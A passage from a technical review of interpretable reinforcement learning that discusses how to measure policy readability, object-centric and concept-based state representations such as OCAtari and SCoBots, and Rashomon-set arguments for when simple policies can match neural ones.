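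Even small neural networks can be too hard for people to work through by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run classifiers by hand. Participants followed written arithmetic instructions to work out a model's answer for one input, then said whether the answer would change if the input changed slightly. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (which add up weighted inputs and turn the total into a probability) and networks with three units in the hidden layer. Participants became slower and less accurate as the number of operations grew, and the largest of these networks were too much for them. So a compact network may be shorter than a deep tree and still be too hard for people to use.

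### Kohler and colleagues' measures

Nobody can run a trial with human readers for each of several thousand policies. The year after the InterpPol workshop, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed a substitute in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They took trained networks from a public collection as experts for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with lists of objects in place of pixels. They then distilled the experts into four kinds of student:

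- linear maps, which add up weighted inputs;
- decision trees, in which each branch tests one input;
- oblique trees, in which each branch tests a weighted sum of inputs;
- small neural networks.

With several sizes of tree and network and many repetitions, they obtained about 40,000 policies.

Next, they rewrote the policies as plain Python programs that carry out every operation in sequence, a step they call unfolding. A standard software library runs a policy's arithmetic with a single command. Before unfolding, policies of the same class got almost the same scores however many parameters they had, probably because fixed overheads and fast array operations masked the differences. Unfolding also puts trees and networks in the same language, so their scores don't depend on which has faster software.

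One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. The state consists of the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$. Unfolded, the policy computes three scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_0 &= 0.969\,p - 30.830\,v + 0.575 && \text{(push left)}\\
y_1 &= -0.205\,p + 22.592\,v - 0.63 && \text{(no push)}\\
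y_2 &= -0.763\,p + 8.237\,v + 0.054 && \text{(push right)}
\end{aligned}
$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at $p=-0.5$, if the car is rolling right at $v=0.02$, the scores are $-0.53$, $-0.08$ and $0.60$, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are $0.71$, $-0.98$ and $0.27$, so the policy pushes left.

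Kohler and colleagues measured how long each program took to compute an action and how many bytes it occupied. The time is a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These two kinds of effort correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, whether trees or networks ranked as more interpretable depended on the measure. Trees ranked higher when the measure was time, but networks could rank higher than trees with similar numbers of parameters when the measure was size. The rankings differed because a tree uses only a few of its branches at each step, while a network uses all its weights. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 branches to read, but choosing an action takes only six comparisons. Kohler and colleagues therefore report both measures throughout, including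 when they study how readability trades off against return.

### Verification time

Kohler and colleagues also compared their measures with one that earlier researchers had proposed, the time a computer needs to prove something about a policy. The query to be checked specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and a program called a solver searches for a state in the first range where the policy chooses an action in the second. In LunarLander, an engineer might ask whether the policy ever pushes the craft towards the ground when it is already close. If the solver finds such a state, the craft may crash. If it proves that none exists, the engineer can rule out that failure.

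They generated 500 random queries for each task and kept those for which the solver proved that no such state existed. Verification time fell exponentially as the policies became more interpretable, whether interpretability was measured by running time or by size.

This support is weaker than it sounds. Kohler and colleagues tested only networks, because verifying trees requires different software whose times would not be comparable. Larger networks take longer to run, occupy more bytes and are harder to verify, so all three measures would agree even if they only tracked network size. The test therefore can't show whether run time or size in bytes is the better measure for comparing a tree with a network, where the two disagree. The verification queries were also random, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to design a set that covers all the risks.

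### Running time and human effort

Running time probably understates how much harder a linear map or a network is for a person to read than a tree, because a processor can multiply $0.969$ by $-0.5$ about as quickly as it can compare two numbers, and a person can't. Size in bytes can also mislead, because a program that calls an input "glucose_one_hour_ago" takes up more space than one that calls it "s[3]", even though the first is easier to read.

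Ringer and Tokic (2026) build on this work in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, but they count a tree's leaves instead because the count doesn't depend on how someone writes the program. They concede that leaf counts may still mislead, since people may find a larger tree easier to read than a smaller one if the larger tree's branches test things they understand.

Running time and size don't measure whether a reader understands the policy's strategy. In the MountainCar policy, $y_2$ is larger than $y_0$ when $39.07\,v > 1.73\,p + 0.52$. Near the bottom of the valley, the policy therefore pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, unless it is rolling left very slowly. Drivers rock a car out of a ditch the same way. A reader could work out hundreds of actions correctly from the three formulas without noticing this strategy.

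Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to similar conclusions as user studies. The studies they cite, from 1999 to 2011, found that people generally understood classifiers more easily as trees than as equations. Running time gives the same ranking, but size can reverse it. Kohler and colleagues count this reversal in favour of their method too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network may be more transparent than a deep tree. The comparison is a weak test if both agreement and disagreement with the user studies count as confirmation.

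Slack and colleagues provide better evidence for running time as a measure of interpretability, because they counted the operations a model performs and found that people did worse as the count rose. They also cite a mixed result from Lage and colleagues, who ran six studies of 150 people each on decision sets, a kind of rule-based classifier. More complex rules slowed readers down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. Both groups studied classifiers, so nobody has yet shown that running time or size predicts how well people understand a policy.

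### Language models as readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) took another route in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. One language model reads a policy written as a program and explains it in ordinary language. A second model gets the explanation, but not the program, and tries to write the program again. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the new program and the original, on the assumption that a readable program is one whose workings survive being put into plain words. For a set $\Pi$ of $n$ programs, this gives

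$$\text{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi} B\big(\pi,\ \mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{L}_e(\pi))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the explainer, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the reconstructor and $B$ is a measure of similarity. The explainer could cheat by dictating the code line by line, so its instructions forbid this, and a third model checks the explanation for programming jargon. The reconstructor gets five attempts, and the best one counts.

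To test the score, Bashir and colleagues made programs harder to read without changing what they do. They began with ten ordinary C programs and with winning entries from a contest for deliberately unreadable code that solved the same problems. GPT-4 reconstructed all of the ordinary programs and none of the others. They then took 20 computer-generated policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game, and padded them with useless lines:

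| Version of the policies | Same action as the original | Same match result as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 useless lines added | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| 23 useless lines added | 73.2% | 49.0% |

For comparison, a different policy picked at random from the same set matched the original's action 73.3% of the time. With 23 useless lines added to the explanation, the reconstructor therefore no longer matched the original's actions more often than a random pick would.

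The padding test shows that the score responds to clutter, but not that it ranks a tree and a network as a person would. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people meant to learn from the policy, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. The score also depends on which language model is used, since one more capable than GPT-4 might reconstruct programs that no person could follow. Kohler and colleagues object that querying language models is too inefficient for large experiments. The score compares how the programs behave, though they incorrectly describe it as based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

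### People as readers

Researchers have rarely tested readable policies with people. Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network for the CartPole task. Participants used each one to predict the policy's action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both more highly. The network had been simplified to use binary weights, and participants who later saw the full version said they would have given up on it. Silva and colleagues based their conclusions on speed and ratings, which leaves open how often the predictions were right.

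For *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four types of policy for the video game Pong was most interpretable. The experts didn't have to read the policies carefully, so their answers are opinions about formats.

Two newer studies tested comprehension. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and a 2026 follow-up by Qian and colleagues had 50 participants. Both groups saw a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, inferred its action in four cases and rated how much they trusted it. Participants saw only one kind of policy, so neither study shows whether trees are easier to follow than other kinds.

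The 2026 study's questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but its printed tree starts with feature 13. The 2025 tree tests features 12, 4 and 2, so the participants probably read that one instead. Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to three levels for legibility, while the performance scores they report come from the full trees. A reader may therefore understand the printed tree without understanding the policy that produced those scores.

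In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers often evaluate explanations without people, or ask people only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. They call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent or working alongside it.

Research on supervised models has produced questions that could also be used to test policies. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measures simulatability by how often people correctly choose a formula's output from several options. It measures decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. A nurse could answer the same kind of question about a dosing rule, such as what happens to the dose as glucose rises from 8 to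 12 mmol/L.

### From single actions to whole episodes

Silva and colleagues and both Ms. Pac-Man studies asked about one state at a time. That may be enough for a classifier, but someone who supervises a policy may have to consult it at every step until the episode ends. If $c_\pi(s)$ is the work of finding the policy's action in state $s$, the expected work over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_\pi(s_t)\right].$$

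This total depends on which states the policy visits, and a policy, unlike a classifier, influences its own inputs. In one of Slack and colleagues' trees, an input that reaches its leaf after five branches takes 17 operations, and one that needs ten branches takes 32. Suppose a dosing tree has the same two paths, with the short one for patients in the healthy range. If its doses keep patients in that range 90% of the time, following the tree takes an average of 18.5 operations per step. If they do so only half the time, the average is 24.5.

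The total also depends on how long the episode lasts. When Kohler and colleagues added up running time over whole episodes, the trade-offs between interpretability and return stayed the same. They still recommend further work, because human operators may read a policy many times during one decision process, and because in some tasks the policy determines the episode's length. They give the example of Acrobot, where the episode ends once the agent succeeds in swinging a jointed arm upwards.

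A good Acrobot policy therefore gives its reader fewer steps to follow. But in CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a policy that drops it after 20 steps gives the reader a twenty-fifth as many steps to follow as an equally complex one that balances it for 500. Measures for a single step can also favour useless policies. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 states that Qian and colleagues recorded, so its tree is a single leaf, the easiest kind of policy to simulate.

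An average over visited states can hide the branches that matter most. Ringer and Tokic simplify trees by running the policy, counting how often it reaches each node and removing the least-visited nodes. They have to check the return after each round of cuts because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. In a dosing tree, the branch for dangerously low glucose might be one of them, and a hospital would want its staff to understand it even if they needed it only once a year.

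To simulate a policy with memory, a person has to work out the new memory as well as the action, and a mistake about the memory can make later predictions wrong. For agents that see only part of the state, *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) combines small trees with an automaton, a diagram of how the agent's memory changes from one step to the next.

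Some researchers want measures that don't depend on readers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) derives logical rules from an agent's behaviour and measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. It also measures how much each feature contributes to the rules and how far two sets of rules differ in form and in meaning. Researchers can use these measures to track a policy through training, or to find that two policies with the same return work differently. The measures don't establish whether anyone can understand the rules.

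A measure of a policy's interpretability also has to cover prediction over several steps, where small errors build up and the reader needs to know the environment as well as the policy. This is a practical reason to judge the transition model separately, as Glanois and colleagues do. A suitable test would give people the policy, a starting state and a description of how the environment works, then ask them where the agent will be after ten steps. The examiner would include some rare but dangerous starting states and compare people's answers with real runs.

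## States that people can read

A one-line rule can still be meaningless to its reader. Agents that play Atari games usually receive the last four frames as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Suppose a policy for Pong moves the paddle up whenever the 3,107th number is above 0.4. Anyone can apply that rule, so the policy is simulatable. But it isn't decomposable, because a pixel has no fixed meaning. It may show the ball in one frame and empty background in the next. The 16 unlabelled features in Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree have much the same defect.

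Rudin and colleagues therefore list the state space as a separate problem (question 10.3). A method that finds small trees or rules can only combine the inputs it gets. They note that relational methods, which build policies from statements about objects, have limited practical use until someone can extract such statements from raw data. They also expect a simpler state space to speed up learning, because the agent has less to explore.

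### Named columns and moving objects

Supervised learning from tables mostly avoids this problem because the columns already have names. A bank's loan records have columns such as income and debt, and a decision tree trained on them uses those names. Image classifiers have no named inputs, so the difference so far depends more on whether the data are tables or images than on whether the task is prediction or control.

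An agent's state usually needs more than current readings. A single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the state has to include an earlier position or a velocity. It may also need a record of past events. In the game Seaquest, a submarine collects divers and has to surface for air. If it surfaces with a diver, its air tank refills, but if it surfaces without one, the player loses a life. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, point out that only a few pixels show whether the submarine is carrying a diver. Two nearly identical images can therefore require different actions, whereas an image classifier can usually give similar images the same label.

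Relations between objects matter too. In Pong, the player needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, but an ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time and can't compare two positions directly. A tree could divide the paddle's 156-pixel range into eight bands of about 20 pixels and compare the ball with the middle of the band the paddle is in. This would take 15 branches, and the tree could still be wrong about the ball's relative position by almost 10 pixels. One branch is enough if the state includes the vertical distance between ball and paddle.

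### From blocks to Atari games

Relational reinforcement learning describes the state as a list of statements. In Blocks World, a standard toy task in which the agent stacks blocks into a target arrangement, the state might be *on(a, b)*, *on(b, table)* and *free(a)*. The rule "if a block is free and in the wrong place, move it to the table" works for any number of blocks. The programmer supplies the vocabulary, and the policy can't use anything the vocabulary leaves out, such as a block's weight.

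Outside toy tasks, someone has to turn measurements into statements. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, found this difficult for data from a numerical simulation. A logical statement is either true or false, but learning works better with quantities that change smoothly. An engineer could treat "glucose is high" as 0.6 true at 10 mmol/L, so that training can adjust the threshold. A nurse reading the rule would then have to work out what it does when its condition is 0.6 true. Graf and Emami describe this trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable".

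*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides object-centric states for Atari games, the most common test bed in the field. These states list the category, position, size and colour of each object on the screen. The software extracts them without learned vision. Its faster method reads the objects from the 128 bytes of the game's memory, using a decoding that the researchers worked out for more than 40 games. To find this decoding, they tracked objects on the screen with hand-written colour filters, looked for bytes that correlated with the objects' properties, and changed bytes to see how the picture changed.

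This method was far more accurate than the learned detectors of the time. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, averaged 93.9 out of 100 over seven games, compared with 77.3 and 31.5 for two learned detectors. However, people have to decide in advance what counts as an object. Delfosse and colleagues chose small things that the agent can interact with, so the walls in Pong and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man count as background and do not appear in the list.

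### Agents that act only on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, as used for supervised image classification, first predicts named concepts from the input, $c = g(x)$, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone, $y = f(c)$. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the idea to agents they call SCoBots. These choose an action in three steps:

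$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t$$

The extractor $\omega$ turns the recent frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$. The function $\mu$ computes the relations $\Gamma_t$ from these objects, using functions that people have chosen, such as distance and speed. The action selector $\rho$ receives only these relations. The researchers train $\rho$ as a small neural network and then distil it into a decision tree. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

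Removing the relations made the tree-based agents worse in six of nine games, but significantly affected the neural version in only one. A network can compute a distance internally from two positions, which a tree can't do.

People supply the concepts here, and they can also delete objects, properties or relations they consider irrelevant. Delfosse and colleagues call the resulting agents "guided". Guidance can include extra rewards based on these concepts, but a readable reward may still be a bad one. In Skiing, they first based a reward on the distance to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. With the extra rewards, guided agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for both unguided and pixel-based agents and −4,336 for people. Much of that gain probably comes from the rewards, so it is weak evidence that readable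 states improve play.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a very simple video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the best possible score is 21. An unguided SCoBot averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for an agent trained on pixels, 14.6 for people and −20.7 for random play.

Delfosse and colleagues traced the path through the SCoBot's tree for one state of the game. The action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. They found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames played by a random agent, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996, so an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle usually lines up with the ball too.

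To test this reading, they made the opponent invisible but left it playing. SCoBots and pixel-based agents that had trained on the normal game both fell to the level of random play. In another version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the modified game does this by repeatedly resetting the paddle to its previous height while the ball travels towards the agent. They report that altering the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance. The second test is more informative because every object looks normal, whereas a missing object might upset even a policy that made only slight use of it.

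Post-hoc explanations had not revealed the problem beforehand. Saliency maps for the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but they didn't show how the agents used each object. The tree made this visible because people could read the relation it tested.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining corrected the fault. The new agent averaged 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so no one could have detected the fault or the repair from ordinary scores. As in CoinRun, where the agent ran to the coin's old position, the training task never distinguished the right cue from the wrong one.

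It is less certain why the agents preferred the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that it was a more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen. This may explain the pixel-based agents' preference, but the SCoBots got their objects from the game's memory, which records objects even when they blink. The repair also depended on someone knowing that a player can manage without seeing the opponent. In tennis, where good players aim away from their opponent, the same deletion might remove useful information.

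Readable states don't prevent such shortcuts either. Blüml and colleagues tested trained agents on altered Atari games, most of them simplified. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars don't move. More than 120 people learned the original games and then tried the altered ones. They did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, while agents mostly did worse. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, 20%, and dropped by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-centric agents, but many changes to the gameplay caused large drops.

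### Grouping states

Another way to simplify a state space is to group states and treat each group as one state. Zahavy and colleagues looked for such groups inside Q-networks trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the 512 activations of a network's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. They then used t-SNE to plot the states on a two-dimensional map, where states with similar activations appear close together.

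In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce above them. The map had one region for digging the tunnel and another for play after the tunnel was open, and the agent left the first region only when it had finished digging. In Seaquest, the map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver.

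People had to work out what the network's groups meant. Zahavy and colleagues wrote code to extract features such as the oxygen level and the number of missing bricks, then coloured the map by these features. This let them find patterns they could not see otherwise. Rudin and colleagues warn, in their discussion of data visualisation, that t-SNE can produce clusters that don't exist in the original data.

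Grouping states can also destroy the Markov property. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent walks to a ball and then returns. Grouping the states by location alone makes the agent seem to choose its direction at random, because the groups don't record whether it has already reached the ball. The researchers built an automatic model that uses groups as states and moves between groups as actions, but they concede that it isn't necessarily Markovian. The model only describes the network, which continues to act on pixels.

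Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, built groups that a policy could act on. They used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure and considered four actions: no treatment, fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, or both. Their policy makes choices only at decision points, which are states where clinicians gave different treatments to similar patients. To qualify, a state must have at least two treatments that were each given in at least 20 sufficiently similar cases.

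Zhang and colleagues sorted the decision points into 33 groups, few enough for doctors to inspect the recommendation for each one. An earlier system for intensive care, which ignored differences in clinical practice, had 750 states. Some patients left a group and returned to it within three steps. In the simplified model, a policy could use such loops to put off a patient's death indefinitely, so they split groups with many loops.

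The inputs already had names, and the clinicians' disagreements determined which states mattered. On held-out records, the estimated value of the new policies was −0.93 or −0.94, compared with −1.11 for the clinicians' own treatment, but nobody treated patients with the policies. The method also gives no advice where clinicians agree, so it can't correct a mistake that they all make.

### Moving the black box

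The main objection to concept-based agents is that they only move the interpretability problem from the policy to perception. A household robot can't look up a cup's position in memory, as an agent in a game can, so it needs a neural network to find the cup in a camera image, and nobody can read that network either. If the network produces a wrong list of objects, a short decision tree that acts on the list may give a clear but false account of the scene.

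One reply is that people can check an extractor more easily than a policy. Anyone can see whether the box marked "ball" surrounds the ball without knowing how the network found it, but people have no comparable way to see whether a move was right. If the agent misses the ball, a developer can also find out whether the extractor misplaced it or the tree selected a bad move. Delfosse and colleagues give this as a reason for using object-centric states.

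The closed loop weakens this reply, because changing the policy also changes the images that the extractor receives. An extractor trained on images from early play may fail on objects that appear only later. Checking the extractor on typical frames can miss errors on rare and dangerous ones.

Another reply is that agents can tolerate some mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues made their extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Neural agents with object-centric inputs still learned comparable policies in every game but Kangaroo. But these errors were random, and a real detector may make the same mistake every time. The test also used neural action selectors instead of trees.

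Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tested the objection directly by giving SCoBots an extractor that learned to find objects without labels, using motion in the images to help. They then trained networks to act on the objects and distilled the networks into sets of if-then rules. The table gives the best average score among the four configurations they tried for each kind of agent.

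| Agent | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Network acting on pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Network, objects from game memory | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Network, objects from learned extractor | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from game memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, objects from learned extractor | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the learned extractor lowered the score only slightly in the best configuration, but the other three sets of rules that used it had negative scores. In Boxing, it lowered the rules' score by 39 points. In Skiing, it mistook many trees for the player. Grandien and colleagues didn't train an agent on Skiing, but this was because its credit assignment problem is too hard to solve without additional techniques. They conclude that errors can accumulate in a modular design. Although the agent's inputs are readable, they also admit that its rules are hard to interpret,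 because there are many of them, their conditions are long, and several rules with conflicting outputs can apply at once.

### Learned objects and proposed concepts

Extractors have improved since then. Many current methods divide an image among a fixed number of "slots", lists of numbers each meant to represent a different part of the scene. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes newer versions that use motion and depth to keep a slot on the same object from frame to frame, or that build on features from large pretrained vision models. According to *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have successfully used slots to detect and track objects and to predict video.

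These methods need no human labels, but their slots are unnamed. A slot may follow the ball perfectly while its 64 numbers are as hard to interpret as the features of the Ms. Pac-Man tree. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) has a similar problem in logic. It can add layers that invent new predicates from complex observations, but someone still has to work out what each invented predicate means.

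Language models can supply some of the missing words. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024), a language model connects the quantities in a policy to their meanings in the task. The system also uses rewards to refine its estimates of where objects are, which improves performance. But rewards reinforce whatever estimates help the agent score, so a number labelled "ball height" could drift away from the ball's real height while keeping its label.

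Models that handle both images and text can also label concepts. *CDE* (2025) describes an earlier method, LICORICE, that uses such a model to reduce human labeling, but people still have to choose the concepts first. *CDE* itself uses the outlines of objects as concepts, which carry over more easily between tasks. Because the model's answers may be wrong, *CDE* treats them as noisy training labels and doesn't feed them directly to the policy. Blüml and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Shindo and colleagues in which a language model generates the predicates themselves. A generated predicate may be readable but irrelevant to the task, or the model may apply it wrongly to the image.

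### Concepts that nobody included

Even an extractor that makes no errors can only output what its vocabulary covers. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are usually deadly, but they change colour when the player can eat them. Suppose that a ghost is edible in 20% of encounters, that eating it earns 5 points, and that touching a deadly one loses 10. A policy that receives colour as an input can chase only the edible ghosts and earn an average of $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ point per encounter. If the vocabulary omits colour, the policy can't tell edible ghosts from deadly ones. Always chasing would then lose an average of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$ points per encounter, so the best fixed choice is to flee, which earns nothing.

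A supervised model loses accuracy when its concepts omit something important. For a policy, the omission can also make an MDP partially observable. The designers may not notice, because poor exploration or too little training could equally explain a low return.

Deleting concepts can therefore raise or lower an agent's score. In experiments by Grandien and colleagues that took objects from the game's memory, a shorter list of concepts raised the best score for rule-based agents in Pong from 4.8 to 15.0, but lowered the best score for neural networks in Boxing from 97.0 to 78.8. Delfosse and colleagues saw a similar drop in Boxing, from 97.1 to 69.0, after they removed several concepts, including the boxers' previous positions. Without those positions, the agent can't tell which way its opponent is moving.

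Some designers add a side channel that passes unnamed information from the network to the action selector. This can restore performance, but the policy may then rely on information nobody can read, so SCoBots have no such channel. Others combine a symbolic policy with a neural one, which leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

It is also unclear what a concept should be. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, notes that most work predicts all concepts in a single layer and assumes that they are easy to perceive. It raises the question of how to handle concepts that depend on one another, as in a hierarchy. For example, a person playing Ms. Pac-Man might think "the ghosts are about to cut me off", a concept that depends on the maze, how the ghosts move and where the player plans to go, and that a list of positions and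 colours would not contain.

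## Whether a simple policy can match a complex one

Even when the state is readable, a ten-line rule may control blood sugar worse than a neural network does. Rudin and colleagues ask under what assumptions a readable policy can match the network (question 10.2). They would prefer to know this before anyone searches for such a policy, because the search can take a lot of computation. Even for supervised models, finding the best small decision tree can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

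For supervised models, Rudin and colleagues find no evidence that readable models are generally less accurate. One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. It can require more than 130 variables but seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple of them.

### The argument for supervised models

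Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, set out to prove that simple models exist before anyone has found them. They start from the Rashomon set. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f^*$ (usually the best one) and a small margin $\varepsilon$, it is

$$R(\mathcal{F}, f^*, \varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{Loss}(f) \le \text{Loss}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

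If the best loan model is wrong about 20% of applicants and the margin is half a percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 20.5%. The argument has three premises:

- Many models perform almost equally well, so the Rashomon set is large.
- The set is large enough to contain a ball, which consists of some complicated function $f$ and every function within a distance $r$ of it.
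- Simple functions approximate complicated ones, so that every complicated function has a simple one within $r$.

The simple function closest to $f$ then lies inside the ball. Every function in the ball belongs to the Rashomon set, so this simple function performs almost as well as the best model. For example, $f$ might be a polynomial with many terms, and the simple function might be a decision tree of limited depth.

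A large set may not satisfy the premise about the ball, because a long, thin set can have a large volume and still have no room for a ball of radius $r$. Size is also hard to define. Semenova and colleagues use the Rashomon ratio, the share of the whole class that belongs to the set. Rudin and colleagues give an example with ten records and a classifier that has a single threshold between 0 and 1. Thresholds that make at most two mistakes cover 40% of the range but produce only 3 of the 11 possible sets of predictions, so the ratio is 0.4 if we measure the range of thresholds and about 0.27 if we count sets of predictions.

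As a rule of thumb, a modeller can run several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, and compare their scores. Similar scores tend to go with a large Rashomon set, which makes it more worthwhile to search for a simple model. Scores are often similar on tables of named features, such as loan records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that modellers who suspect noise in their data can expect simpler models to do well, even if they don't know how much noise there is.

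### The same argument for policies

For policies, expected return takes the place of loss. If $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_0]$ and $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the class $\Pi$, the Rashomon set is

$$R(\Pi, \pi^*, \varepsilon) = \{\, \pi \in \Pi : V(\pi) \ge V(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Many policies plausibly do almost equally well. For example, an agent crossing an empty grid to a point 10 squares up and 10 squares to the right has 184,756 shortest routes, all with the same return.

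Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, in effect measured a Rashomon ratio, although they didn't use the term. For each of five classic control tasks, they drew the weights of 10,000 linear policies at random and ran each policy for 20 episodes without training it. More than 3% of the policies solved CartPole, so random guessing would find a solution in about 33 attempts on average. No linear policy reached the threshold for solving any of the other four tasks.

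One of those four was MountainCarContinuous, in which the policy chooses how hard to push the car. The best linear policy scored 0, while the best randomly drawn network with two small hidden layers scored 96, above the threshold of 90. The linear policies may have scored poorly only because of how the researchers drew the weights, not because the task needs a network. Most of the weights were between −2 and 2, and the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so a typical linear policy hardly reacts to speed. A linear policy with a much larger weight on speed could push the car in the direction it is already rolling. Rudin and colleagues warn of a similar problem for supervised models, where the choice of parameters can make a Rashomon set look larger or smaller than it is.

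The premises about the ball and about approximation are harder to apply to policies, because a policy's actions affect which states it visits. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the margin is 5 points. A classifier that disagrees with the best model on 5% of 100 inputs makes at most five more mistakes. For a policy, the worst-case bound of Ross and colleagues, $T^2\varepsilon$ (where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate), guarantees a loss of at most 5 points only if the simple policy departs from the complex one in at most 0.05% of the states that the complex one visits. If no mistake loses more than 2 points when the complex policy takes over afterwards, their other bound allows errors in 2.5% of the states that the simple policy visits. The argument is therefore much stronger for tasks in which the agent can recover from mistakes.

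Experiments confirm that return can be very sensitive to small changes in a policy's weights. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) slightly changed the weights of policies during behaviour cloning and measured the imitation loss and the reward. The loss changed smoothly, but the reward fluctuated sharply, with good and bad policies very close together. This is evidence against a ball of good policies around those particular policies, but the argument needs only one such ball somewhere in the class.

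How much a policy's weights can change before it fails also depends on how it was trained. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) added random noise to the weights of policies that solved a task and measured how much noise made half of 64 noisy copies fail. Policies trained by evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as those trained by PPO, a common policy-gradient method, though the exact ratio depended on the threshold for failure. Still, half the policies in such a region fail, so it is not a ball in the sense the argument requires, and distance between weights is not the same as distance between behaviours.

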